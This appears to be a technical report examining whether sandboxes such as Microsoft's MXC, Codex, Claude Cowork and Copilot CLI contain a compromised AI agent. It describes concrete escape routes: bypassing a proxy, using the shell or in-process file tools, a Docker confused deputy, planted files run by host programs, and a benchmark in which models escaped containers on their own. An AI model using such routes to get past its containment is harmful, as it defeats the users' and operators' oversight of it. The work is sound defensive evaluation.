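Testing with a cooperative model can also hide faults in the container. Li and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested check access in individual tools but not in the process as a whole. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A cooperative model might accept the refusal, and testers would then record that the limit works. Testers who assume the agent is compromised have to try the shell. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to agents being designed to treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems are designed on the assumption that a running program may be hostile.

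A hostile document, a malicious add-on confined with the agent, and a misbehaving model can at worst control everything the agent does, so the argument can cover all three by assuming that worst case. Malware on the host, the fourth starting point for an attack, needs separate treatment because it begins outside the containment boundary.

The main objection is that this standard is too strict for useful products. Few people would give an enemy access to their documents, but an agent that can't open documents is not much help. Anthropic's products illustrate this tradeoff. Its claude.ai chat service runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, which limits the possible damage but keeps the agent away from the user's files. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, and any failure during the machine's startup made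 the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop onto the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the host. The company says that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still restricts the code, but both changes left more software outside the virtual machine.

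This objection applies more to how much access an agent receives than to the assumption that it is compromised, since a vendor can let an agent send email and still satisfy the top claim. For harm inside the workspace, the vendor can add a weaker claim that the model resists hostile instructions at a measured rate. Users can then see which protections depend on the model.

### The Claude Cowork dispute

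Whether a finding refutes a containment claim can depend on where the attacker starts. On 1 July 2026, the security company Armadin published an attack on Claude Cowork for Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) explains that a Windows service passes commands into Cowork's virtual machine, but only from programs with Anthropic's digital signature. The design relied on signed programs running only Anthropic's code. Armadin ran its own code inside a signed program, and the service passed on parts of Armadin's commands without inspecting them. The attack gave the researchers full control inside the virtual machine and removed its network restrictions, and they sent the machine's password file to an outside server.

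The attack began on Windows and entered the virtual machine, where it broke out of an inner sandbox into the rest of that machine. In SiliconANGLE's account, it did not cross back to Windows.

Armadin had reported the attack on 20 March. Anthropic answered four days later that the attack did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. There is a good case for this position, since a program running under the user's account can usually read the user's documents and send them over the internet without using Cowork. Anthropic built the virtual machine to protect the computer from the agent, and Armadin's attacker starts outside it. Premise 3 concerns attacks from inside the boundary, so this attack does not refute it.

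Armadin argues that the service should have confined each program to its own session instead of relying on the program to respect that limit. The company also warns that a virtual machine on a non-technical person's computer creates a space that security software struggles to inspect. Anthropic concedes in its own post that the isolation containing Claude also keeps detection software out. So even malware that already has the user's files could gain a hiding place with an unrestricted connection.

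Anthropic's reply is convincing if the claim covers only code inside the virtual machine, but less so if it also covers suppliers. Cowork's local connectors run on the host, so a malicious connector's supplier may already have the code execution that Anthropic treats as a precondition. Armadin's reported attack did not use a connector, so this route is an inference. Anthropic treats local connectors like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow, but in a household the owner usually decides. The reply would also not cover an attack that starts inside the virtual machine and reaches the host's files, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported of Cowork on Macs later that month.

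### What the threat catalogues leave out

Analysts can check their lists of threats against public catalogues. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed. Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, describes the ten risks: hijacked goals, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of users' trust, and rogue agents. The list covers hostile documents, malicious suppliers and misbehaving models, but has no category for malware already on the host.

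OWASP also ranks risks for language-model applications in general. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition keeps prompt injection first and moves excessive agency from sixth in 2025 to third. Excessive agency concerns the power an application gives its model to act.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue, ATLAS. It separates tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, from techniques, the methods for reaching them. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. OWASP's short list helps an analyst check that no whole kind of risk has been forgotten, while ATLAS is better for describing an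 attack path step by step. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped the steps of incidents involving the OpenClaw agent to find the techniques that attackers rely on most. A control that blocks one of these techniques may close several attack paths at once.

Neither catalogue measures whether a particular container would stop an attack. ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting, but that grade describes the attack, not the defences on a given PC. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, makes a similar complaint and recommends a newer scheme, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. It scores seven layers of a sandbox, such as its file and network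 limits, from 0 for no enforcement to 4 if the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox. The article says that nearly all the scores published so far come from reading documentation, not from hands-on tests.

A catalogue of known attacks can also miss an absent protection if nobody has yet exploited its absence. Li and colleagues therefore listed 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in current agents. They judged 65 to be missing, most of them protections, including limits on resource use and records that the agent cannot alter. Their method supports the side claim that the argument has left nothing out better than a list of attacks does, though it can find only missing mechanisms that the textbooks describe.

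## What separates an agent from the rest of the computer?

Premise 1 of the containment argument is that every route by which an agent acts passes through the boundary. Testing this premise starts with the mechanism that forms the boundary. Windows has several such mechanisms, from a second user account to a small virtual machine, and they differ in what the agent still shares with the user.

Windows makes most access decisions by comparing two records. Every process has a *token*, which lists the process's identities and privileges. Every file has an *access control list*, which names the identities that may use the file and what they may do with it. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the token with the list and either opens the file or returns an error. A containment mechanism can give the agent a weaker token, change the lists on the files, or run the agent on a different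 kernel.

### A second account and a second desktop

In the late-2025 preview of agent workspace, the agent has its own account, so the kernel treats its requests much like those from another person who uses the PC. The kernel blocks access to most of the user's profile, but the user can give agents access to six personal folders.

The separate session protects the user from an agent that works through the screen. Programs on one desktop can often read the shared clipboard and send simulated keystrokes to each other. An agent in its own session has a different desktop and clipboard, so it should not be able to type into the user's banking window or read a password the user has just copied. Microsoft says separate sessions also make it harder for an agent to imitate another program's window.

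The agent and the user still share the kernel, the hardware, and the apps and folders that every account can use. The kernel separates agent from user with the same account checks that have separated the human users of Windows PCs for decades.

### One policy, several containers

MXC separates the policy that sets an agent's limits from the mechanism that enforces them. A developer writes the policy in JSON, a text format for structured data. It lists the folders that the code may read and those it may change, and specifies whether the code may use the network, the clipboard or the screen. In an example from Microsoft's notes to the June 2026 preview, a one-line Python program may read the installed tools and write temporary files, but may not connect to the network or run for more than 30 seconds.

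Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, used the source code Microsoft published for that preview to trace what happens next. A program called wxc-exec.exe reads the policy, chooses a container, and translates the policy into restrictions the container supports. It then runs the command and returns the output. Unless a later source confirms them, the details below are known only from the preview. Microsoft warned at the time that nobody should treat MXC's containers as security boundaries yet.

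**Process containers** are the lightest kind. On Windows they use AppContainer, a sandbox built into the system. A program in an AppContainer has its own identity in addition to the user's, and starts with almost no access. It can open a file only if both the user and the container's identity have access. Developers add broad kinds of access, such as connecting to the internet, through permissions called capabilities.

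Holmwood found that MXC creates the program in a suspended state and attaches the restrictions before letting it run, so the program never starts without them. MXC also gives the program fresh environment variables, which are named settings that one program passes to another and often include access keys. The policy can also block the clipboard and simulated input. If the program needs no windows, MXC can block its access to win32k, the large part of the Windows kernel that handles graphics. The contained program still shares the rest of the kernel and the user's session.

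The preview had three ways to apply the file rules, and MXC chose the strongest one that the PC supported:

- *BaseContainer.* MXC gives Windows the whole policy in a single call, and Windows builds the restricted process.
- *The Brokered File System.* A Windows component checks each file request against a list of permitted paths. Standard builds of MXC left this option out, so in practice the choice was between the other two.
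- *Changes to the files' access control lists.* MXC adds an entry for the container's identity to each folder in the policy and removes the entry afterwards.

The last method alters the user's own file system. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)*, a personal blog post by demondelap1ace (2026), reports that the preview allowed this method by default, and that if the clean-up failed, MXC ignored the error and tried again the next time it started. The post also describes a policy that produced an error under BaseContainer but blocked access under the fallback. A developer could not tell from the policy file which method was in use. A vendor might therefore test one method while a customer's PC used another, which would break premise 6.

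Current requirements seem to narrow this gap. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* says its Copilot agent's sandbox needs a PC that supports BaseContainer, so Copilot should not need the fallback. Microsoft has also raised its minimum. The preview accepted any build of Windows 11 24H2, released in late 2024, but process containers now need build 26100.9278 or later on that version, according to IlSoftware.it. But the published requirements don't match exactly. GitHub lists Windows 11 versions 25H2 and 26H1, while IlSoftware.it lists 24H2, 25H2 and 26H2. An assurance case would have to list the exact builds it covers.

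**Session containers**, like agent workspace, use a separate account and session, but MXC creates the account for the job. In the preview code, MXC has Windows create an agent user account, shares the folders named in the policy, starts the session and runs the program. At the end, it stops the session and deletes the account. This account cannot open the user's profile, the user's part of the registry (the database where Windows keeps settings), or the secrets that Windows encrypts for that user.

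Holmwood could not determine what else the account can access, because the Windows component that creates it had not been released. If it is an ordinary local account, an agent can open anything available to every account on the PC, but it can open less if Windows gives the account a more restricted token. A vendor would need to determine which applies before claiming that a session container confines an agent to the folders in its policy.

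In June, Microsoft planned to begin with sessions that had no interactive desktop. But according to Clubic, the released version includes session containers with their own graphical environment, where an agent can use ordinary apps during long tasks.

**Linux containers** run through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which uses a virtual machine to run Linux programs on Windows. The contained program uses the virtual machine's Linux kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the Windows kernel. The shared parts are the Windows folders that the policy makes available to the container. If the policy allows no network access, the container has no network connection.

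Filtering by destination was weaker in the preview. MXC placed the filtering rules inside the container, which had to run with the privilege to manage its own network. A hostile program with the same privilege might be able to delete the rules. This is an inference from the design, because Holmwood described the code but did not attack it. Microsoft has since released the underlying technology for testing, according to its *WSL container is now available for public preview*.

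**Micro virtual machines** start faster than full virtual machines but still have their own kernels. Their separation depends on the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among virtual machines. The preview supported two kinds, which handle files differently. With NanVix, MXC copies the permitted files into a temporary area, gives the program only those copies, and copies changed files back to the user's folders if the program ends normally. Hyperlight gives a Python program direct access to permitted folders, but returns the virtual machine to a saved state before each run, so nothing one task leaves in the machine's memory can influence the next. Clubic reports that micro virtual machines were still experimental in October 2026.

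The preview could also use Windows Sandbox, an older feature that opens a temporary copy of Windows in a virtual machine. MXC kept that virtual machine running between commands, so changes made by one script could affect the next. Clubic's list of the container types in the general release omits Windows Sandbox.

### A file request and a network request

Suppose an attacker has used hidden text in an electricity invoice to take over an agent that uses a process container. The attacker wants a tax return in Documents. The container's policy lets the agent's commands read and change files in Downloads but blocks network access.

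The model issues a tool call with a short Python script to open the tax return. The runtime gives the script and the policy to MXC, which starts Python in the container. Python requests the file from Windows. The user's account has permission to read it, but the container's identity does not, so Windows returns an "access denied" error. MXC passes the error to the runtime, which passes it to the model. The model can then try a different route in its next tool call.

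The script might instead read a file in Downloads, which the policy allows, and try to send it to the attacker's server. In the preview code, MXC could enforce a network block by withholding the AppContainer capability for internet access. Windows would then refuse the connection, and the data would stay on the PC.

A policy that allows some destinations and blocks others is harder to enforce. Holmwood found code that creates Windows Firewall rules for particular hosts and ties them to the container's identity, so that they don't affect other programs. But Microsoft's notes to the same preview said that Windows did not yet support host filtering, so the presence of the code did not show that a developer could rely on it.

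The preview did support a proxy, an intermediary that forwards only approved connections. MXC passed the proxy settings to programs through environment variables. A well-behaved program, such as a package installer, follows these settings, but a hostile one can ignore them and connect directly. Holmwood reports that direct connections escaped the filter on both Windows and Linux. Tests with ordinary software would miss this problem because such software mostly follows the settings.

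Some of these limits have changed. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes by dsebastien updated in October 2026, lists denied folders on Windows and proxy confinement on Linux and macOS among the changes. Useful evidence that the container allows connections only to approved destinations would be a test in which a program inside the released version tries to connect without the proxy and fails.

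### How Codex and Cowork draw the line

OpenAI built a Windows sandbox for its Codex coding agent before Microsoft announced MXC. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) explains the design, and *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) dates that post to 13 May 2026. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, write only within the project folder, and use the internet only if the user allows it. These settings protect files from unwanted changes much better than they protect secrets from being read. Once the user allows internet access, little in the sandbox prevents a command from reading a private document and sending it out.

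Wiesen rejected three mechanisms that Windows already had:

- AppContainer suited apps that know in advance what they need, whereas Codex runs whatever developer tools a task requires.
- Windows Sandbox offered stronger separation but kept the agent away from the user's real project and tools. It is also missing from Windows Home, the edition on many household PCs.
- Integrity levels, which stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files, would have required OpenAI to mark the project folder as less trusted. Any other low-trust program could then have written to it.

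OpenAI's first design ran commands under the user's own account but with a *write-restricted token*, which allows a write only if both the user and a second identity on the token have permission. OpenAI created this second identity and gave it write access to the project folder, except for a few sensitive subfolders, including the one that holds the project's version history.

The network limits in this first design were only advisory. Codex set environment variables that pointed network tools to a dead address and put fake versions of some remote-connection programs ahead of the real ones. Wiesen concluded that hostile code could easily bypass these limits and that some harmless programs would do so by accident. Windows Firewall can block traffic, but it cannot target the extra identity on a restricted token, and a rule for the user's account would have affected all the user's other programs.

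OpenAI therefore moved the commands to separate accounts. With an administrator's approval, Codex now creates two local users, one for commands with network access and one for commands without it. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the second. The new users cannot normally read another person's profile, so the setup program grants them read access to that profile and other common folders. A separate account usually hides the user's files, as it does in agent workspace, but here OpenAI used separate accounts mainly to control network access and restored most of the read access.

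Codex also supports MXC, whose process containers rely on the AppContainer technology that Wiesen had rejected. MXC lets a developer specify folder and network access for each command, which may answer part of his objection. It is unclear whether MXC will replace the two-account design. The two designs use different identities and file permissions, so the answer affects what an evaluator should test.

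Claude Cowork puts more of the computer out of reach. Holmwood describes a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with a list of approved network destinations and seccomp, a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the kernel. He places the whole agent inside the virtual machine, which was true of the first version, but Anthropic has since moved the agent's loop and local connectors to the host. The hypervisor now separates only the generated code from the user's system.

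### Macs, Linux and phones

OpenAI uses Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, to contain Codex, and MXC uses it too. The software that starts a command writes a profile, which is a list of rules about files and system services. The new process applies the profile to itself just before it loads the command, and the macOS kernel then enforces the rules. The command still shares that kernel, and any files the profile allows, with the rest of the computer. MXC's profiles first deny everything, then allow specific actions, and finally deny access to the folders that the developer has excluded. Seatbelt uses the last rule that matches, so an exclusion overrides a broader permission.

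Seatbelt cannot filter outgoing connections by host name. In the preview, a Mac program whose policy listed approved hosts could therefore still reach any host. MXC rejected policies that listed blocked hosts, so a developer would at least have noticed that those did not work.

MXC's Linux version had a different weakness. It uses Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the system. The code Holmwood quotes first makes the whole file system readable, then adds write access to approved folders and hides denied ones. On Windows, an AppContainer starts with almost no access to the user's files. A developer who tested a policy on Windows and then reused it on Linux could therefore expose every file the user can read, except those in denied folders. Test results from one operating system can't support a containment claim about another, even when the policy file is identical.

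Phones began with stronger separation between apps than desktop computers did. Android gives each app its own Linux user ID, which the kernel uses to keep other apps out of its private files. iOS runs each third-party app in a sandbox with its own storage area. An agent that runs as a normal app cannot directly open another app's database, though it often could on a desktop computer.

To be useful, a phone agent needs ways to cross those separations. Apps can offer specific actions to assistants through App Intents on Apple devices and AppFunctions on Android. The receiving app's code then determines what to return, so part of the enforcement moves from the operating system to the app. Android's accessibility services give broader access because they can read the screen and press buttons in other apps. An agent with that permission could read a bank balance from the screen without opening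 the banking app's private files, so testing only file access would wrongly suggest that the agent was contained.

| Mechanism | What the agent and user still share | What enforces the separation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Kernel; apps installed for everyone; approved personal folders | Windows kernel, through accounts and sessions | Preview, described in late 2025 |
| MXC process container on Windows | Kernel; user's session; folders in the policy | Windows kernel, through AppContainer | Generally available |
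| MXC session container | Kernel; shared folders; possibly anything open to all accounts | Windows kernel, through accounts and sessions | Included in the October 2026 release |
| MXC Linux container | Windows folders made available to it | Linux kernel and hypervisor | Offered by MXC; Microsoft announced WSL containers as a public preview |
| MXC micro virtual machine | Copied or shared folders; hypervisor | Hypervisor | Experimental |
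| Codex's own Windows sandbox | Kernel; most files, for reading | Windows kernel for files; Windows Firewall for the network | In use when OpenAI described it in May 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | Folders the user connects; hypervisor | Hypervisor and a network filter | Released; agent loop and local connectors run outside |
| Seatbelt on macOS | Kernel; files in the profile | macOS kernel | Used by Codex; also used by MXC |

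### The whole agent, or only the commands it runs?

The enforcement points in the table apply only to programs inside the container. Clubic notes that even in an app that has adopted MXC, the protection covers only the tasks that the app isolates. Developers can contain an entire agent or only the commands it runs. Microsoft's example of the narrower approach is Sai, an agent whose maker uses MXC to limit shell commands. MXC may contain more of OpenClaw, since Microsoft says that the agent's gateway, one of its long-running programs, uses MXC on Windows.

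GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, shows what the narrower pattern can leave out. When GitHub (2026) introduced the agent's sandbox in June, it said the first release isolated shell commands and broader isolation would follow. In its current instructions, GitHub says the sandbox covers "most of the commands and tools" that Copilot uses. The user has to turn it on, and can turn it off for a single session unless an organisation's settings prevent that.

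dsebastien, in *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, reports that Copilot's built-in file tools are among the exceptions. They run inside the Copilot program, which is itself outside the sandbox. Copilot checks their requests against the policy, but the operating system does not apply the container's restrictions to them. This report comes from a personal website. GitHub's own documentation supports the general point for other tools: GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* describes web requests and connections to remote MCP servers as operations that happen within the program's own process.

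Suppose the agent in the tax return example works this way, and its Python script has failed because the container's identity cannot read Documents. The attacker then has the model call the built-in file tool instead. If dsebastien is right, Copilot opens the file under the user's identity, so Windows would allow it. Only Copilot's own check of the file path could then stop the attacker from reading the tax return.

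That check could still work. An attacker who controls the model does not necessarily control Copilot's code, and a well-written program can block a forbidden path however many times the model requests it. But a vendor needs different evidence for a check in the application than for one in Windows. Researchers can test the Windows check as a single mechanism that many agents share, whereas someone has to examine each application's own code, including how it handles shortcuts, alternative spellings of a path and files that change between the check and the opening. This work has to be repeated after every relevant update. A mistake would expose everything the user can open, because the application runs with the user's rights.

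MXC keeps the policy out of reach of anything inside the container. In the narrower pattern, however, only the command runs there, and the runtime outside supplies the policy. A command cannot loosen its own limits, but an attacker who took over the runtime could start the next command with a broader policy or no container. A malicious add-on running inside the runtime might be able to do this without breaking any isolation mechanism.

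Containing the whole agent would close these routes, but the container would usually need an open network connection, because the runtime usually has to reach a model on the company's servers. The container would also need to hold the agent's sign-in credentials. With the narrower pattern, a developer can give commands no network access, as Codex does by default. This protection is incomplete, because the commands' output still goes back to the runtime and then to the model. If the runtime also offers a tool for web requests, the model may be able to use it to send that output elsewhere.

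By default, commands in Copilot's sandbox can also use the user's sign-ins for Git, a tool that stores and shares versions of code, and for GitHub's command-line program. A developer who wants the agent to publish a change may need this. The sandbox's file restrictions still apply, but they only protect folders on the PC, so a command can act on the user's online projects.

A developer could divide the agent further by putting the runtime in a container with network access but few files, and its commands in another with files but no network access. File tools and local connectors would run in the second container or in their own. The runtime would still carry data between the two, so this would not prevent every leak, but every file request would be made under an identity that the operating system restricts.

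For Copilot as dsebastien describes it, premise 1 is false if "the boundary" means the operating system's container. GitHub could narrow its claim to contained commands, or include the application's own checks in the boundary and supply evidence for them. To test either claim, a reviewer would list every tool the agent can call, including those added by connectors, and record which process carries out each request and which identity it runs under. Any tool that runs as the user, outside the container, needs a separate argument.

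## Can a compromised agent gain access beyond its workspace?

The third premise of the containment argument is that nothing inside the boundary can break or bypass it. An attacker who controls an agent can make this premise false in three ways. In the earlier example, the agent sorts Downloads while its container keeps it out of Documents, where the user stores a tax return. The attacker can exploit a flaw in the software that enforces the limit, such as the Windows kernel. The attacker can also get a program with wider access to open the tax return for the agent. Finally, the agent can save a file in Downloads, as its policy allows, and one of the user's own programs can later run that file with the user's full access, giving the attacker the tax return even though the container enforced every rule correctly.

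### Flaws in the enforcing software

An agent in a process container shares the Windows kernel with every other program on the PC. If the kernel mishandles an unusual request from the agent's process, the process may be able to overwrite the kernel's memory and give itself an administrator's identity. Windows would then let it open the tax return, because the file's access list permits that identity. In a virtual machine, a similar flaw would give the attacker control of only the virtual machine's own kernel. Reaching the user's files would take a second flaw or a shared folder.

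The enforcing software can also work as written and still have a gap in its rules. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe two such gaps among the escapes that their company, Pillar Security, found in AI coding tools. On Macs, the sandbox for Google's Antigravity allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list omitted some system features that could run code outside the sandbox. OpenAI's Codex CLI let certain commands run without approval because their names suggested they only read data, but one of them could do more with particular options. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw. Google accepted the Antigravity report as a valid vulnerability but lowered its rating, because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions.

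Pillar sells software that monitors agents on people's computers, so it has an interest in finding sandboxes inadequate. But the vendors' fixes and replies support most of its findings.

### Can a model find the way out by itself?

Exploiting a flaw in a container used to take a skilled person. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do it alone. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, put each model in a Linux container with a command line and told it to escape. A run succeeded only if the model returned a short code hidden in a file outside the container. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still isolated from the researchers' own systems.

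The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers added. Some of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes, and others are flaws in the container software or the Linux kernel. An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them, and two other experts checked the grades.

In the first round, each model attempted every task five times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their runs. Both succeeded 40% of the time on tasks of difficulty 3, and no model solved any task of difficulty 4 or 5. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18% of its runs.

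Five failed attempts at a task are too few to be reassuring. If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails five times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. That probability is still 5% when *p* is 0.45, so a model that succeeds nearly half the time could still fail all five attempts.

The second round's results support this. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once, including those of difficulty 4 and 5. The researchers had also raised the limit on the text a model could process per run from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, so the improvement did not come from the new model alone. Mythos Preview failed in 14 runs, and it crashed the sandbox in all of them. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in a real deployment. A home user, however, might simply restart the agent.

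The benchmark shows that a capable model will probably find a known weakness if its container has one, and many of the first-round runs cost about a dollar. A vendor therefore can't treat a missing update or a careless setting as a minor defect that only an expert could exploit, and premise 3 holds at most for PCs with current updates. The results don't estimate how often containers have flaws, since every container in the benchmark had one. The tasks also left out undiscovered flaws and attacks on the hypervisor, and they used Linux containers rather than AppContainer, the technology behind MXC's process containers on Windows.

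Setting up a container correctly is also difficult. During development, models found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended, two of which used default login details they had left in the virtual machine. The researchers closed all four, but if specialists building a containment test made these mistakes, a developer adding MXC to an office assistant is likely to make similar ones.

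### Helpers with more authority than the agent

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that could write to a system folder because it kept its usage statistics there. The same folder held a file of billing records, which users had no permission to change. When a user told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, it overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority to do something for someone who lacks that authority.

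Many background services on a modern PC could become confused deputies, because they accept requests from ordinary programs and often have more access than those programs. Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, depends on one such service. Cohen and colleagues found that agents in Codex, Cursor (another coding tool) and Google's Gemini CLI could use this service to run code outside their sandboxes. The designers had restricted the agent's process but not the services it could send requests to. Pillar now lists this problem as fixed.

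Windows has had similar trouble with its own services. Most owners of home PCs are administrators, but Windows runs their programs with limited rights and asks for consent when a program needs more. For years it did this through User Account Control (UAC), which runs a person's limited and administrator programs under the same account. Microsoft designed a replacement, Administrator Protection, which runs administrator programs under a separate hidden account. James Forshaw (2026) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding undiscovered security flaws, reviewed it before release and found nine ways for a limited program to gain administrator rights without asking the user.

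Five of the nine involved accessibility software. A screen reader has to read and control other programs' windows, including those of administrator programs. A Windows service therefore starts such software with extra authority, without asking for consent, so that disabled users are not locked out. The service first checks that the program has a trusted signature and comes from a protected folder. Forshaw found several ways to make a program load his code after it had passed those checks. In one case, the service resolved a file's path to its true location for the check, but then used the original, unresolved path to start the program.

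Microsoft fixed all nine bypasses, some before release and some through later security updates. It also stopped running accessibility software under the limited user's account, which removed the shared files and settings that some attacks used. The feature was off on 1 December 2025 while Microsoft dealt with a compatibility problem. Google Project Zero considers that problem unlikely to be related to the bypasses.

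Forshaw's findings concern people's ordinary programs, not contained agents. They matter most for agents whose runtime is outside the container, in the user's session, because an attacker who takes over the runtime starts from the same position as Forshaw's limited program. They are also a reason for caution about MXC's session containers, which need Windows services to create accounts and start sessions for an agent. An evaluator would have to list every service the contained program can contact and determine whose permissions each one checks before acting.

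A July 2026 report on Claude Cowork describes an attack that used a software flaw and overly broad file access to get an agent outside its workspace. According to The Next Web, Cowork's virtual machine had a writable connection to the whole file system of the Mac it ran on, reserved for the virtual machine's administrator account. Researchers at Accomplish AI took over that account through a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel. The agent could then read and change files across the Mac, including login keys, outside the folder the user had connected and without any permission prompt.

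The file-sharing connection gave the virtual machine access to every file the Mac's user could open, so the only real barrier was the virtual machine's Linux kernel, which the attacker could reach directly. Nothing in this account suggests that the hypervisor failed. A connection limited to the chosen folder would have contained the same attack.

Accomplish AI published its findings on 23 July and estimated that they affected about 500,000 Mac users. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, though the next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default. The Next Web reports that people who run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten the configuration themselves. Anthropic had rejected Armadin's earlier report because that attack required the attacker to be able to run code on the host already. Accomplish AI's attack began inside the virtual machine and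 reached the host, so premise 3 is false for the local Mac configuration that its researchers tested.

### Files that the user's own programs trust

Many sandboxes for coding agents let the agent write freely inside the project folder, on the assumption that this can't affect anything outside it. But a software project contains more than text for people to read. Its settings tell other programs how to build, test and start the code, and some of those programs act on the settings as soon as they find them. Cohen and colleagues found four break-outs in which the agent wrote only to files it had permission to change, and a program outside the sandbox then ran what the agent had written:

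| Product | Assumption that failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The copy of Python in the project folder is still the one the user installed | Fix and public advisory |
| Cursor | Settings for Git, the version-control tool, are always in a folder with the usual name | Fix in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Commands set to run automatically at certain points were the user's choice | Fix in version 3.0.0 |
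| Antigravity | Tasks listed in the project's settings were the user's choice | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |

The same problem arises without any flaw in the coding tool. OpenAI says commands started by Codex, including package managers and test runners, inherit its sandbox. Suppose a compromised agent alters one of the project's packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. The sandbox confines the altered code while Codex runs the project, but if the user later runs the project from an ordinary command window, that code has the user's full access.

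Household files are less likely to contain build settings, but an agent could leave a spreadsheet that contains a macro or a program disguised as an invoice. Some files could do harm without the user opening them. File Explorer reads pictures to draw thumbnails, and Windows Search reads documents to index them. Both run outside the container, so a malformed file could exploit a flaw in either one there.

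If code written by a compromised agent runs with the user's access, the attacker can reach beyond the workspace, whichever program started the code. Vendors can argue that this isn't a containment failure because running files from strangers has always carried some danger, and Google's reply to Pillar treats the user's decision to trust a project as a reason to rate the problem lower. That is reasonable for deciding which flaw to fix first. But a containment argument assumes the attacker already controls the agent. It can't rely on that decision, or on the user's earlier check of the project, because the agent can change the files afterwards.

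A vendor has several ways to close this route, but none is complete. It can stop the agent from creating programs or changing settings that start them, but it has to know every kind of file that other software might run. It can run those other programs under the agent's restrictions, which works for a coding tool's own extensions but not for everything on a PC. Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording which files the agent created, so that later programs can treat them as untrusted. MXC's NanVix containers copy changed files back to the user's folders when a task ends. A developer can inspect the files at that point, but copying alone doesn't remove anything harmful.

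To test this route, an evaluator would have the agent write every kind of file its policy permits, each with harmless code that reports when it runs. The evaluator would then use the PC normally for a while and record which reports come from outside the container. An evaluator who stopped looking for escapes when the agent stopped would miss all four of the break-outs in the table.

### What Microsoft promises to repair

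A vendor's promise to repair break-outs affects what happens when someone finds a flaw, but it does not show that a container is sound today. Microsoft publishes its criteria for repairing flaws in Windows. A flaw meets them if it violates the purpose of a *security boundary* (a separation that Microsoft undertakes to defend) or a security feature, and is severe enough. Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for such flaws "where commercially reasonable". It considers other flaws for a future version of Windows.

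The list of boundaries does not name MXC or agent workspace, and anything the list leaves out is not a boundary by default. But it does name most of the mechanisms that MXC relies on:

- AppContainer, which MXC's process containers use on Windows
- the separations between user accounts and between sessions, which its session containers use
- the separation between virtual machines under Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor
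- the separation between ordinary programs and the kernel

An AppContainer flaw that lets a program break out of an MXC process container should therefore qualify for a security update if it is severe enough.

A mistake in MXC's own code is a harder case, because the AppContainer promise covers only access beyond the capabilities that a container has received. If MXC misread a policy and gave the agent access to Documents, AppContainer would correctly allow the agent to open the tax return, and nobody would have broken a listed boundary. In its notes to the preview, Microsoft warned against treating MXC's containers as security boundaries and admitted that MXC sometimes generated "overly permissive" policies, which it said it would correct before wider release. Since that release, Microsoft does not appear to have said whether it now regards any MXC container as a security boundary in its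 own right.

Even without a flaw, a policy can fail to restrict an agent. According to Exame, MXC has three modes. One blocks forbidden operations, another blocks and records them so that administrators can see what the agent needed, and a permissive mode records them without blocking them. An agent in permissive mode isn't contained, so anyone claiming containment has to specify the mode.

In its Windows Server documentation, Microsoft says that it does not consider a shared kernel a sufficient boundary between workloads when one of them may be hostile, and it recommends containers with their own virtual machines. An AppContainer is a different mechanism, with tighter limits on what a program may do. But a compromised agent in an AppContainer still shares a kernel with the user it could harm, so the same reasoning about what happens if the kernel fails applies.

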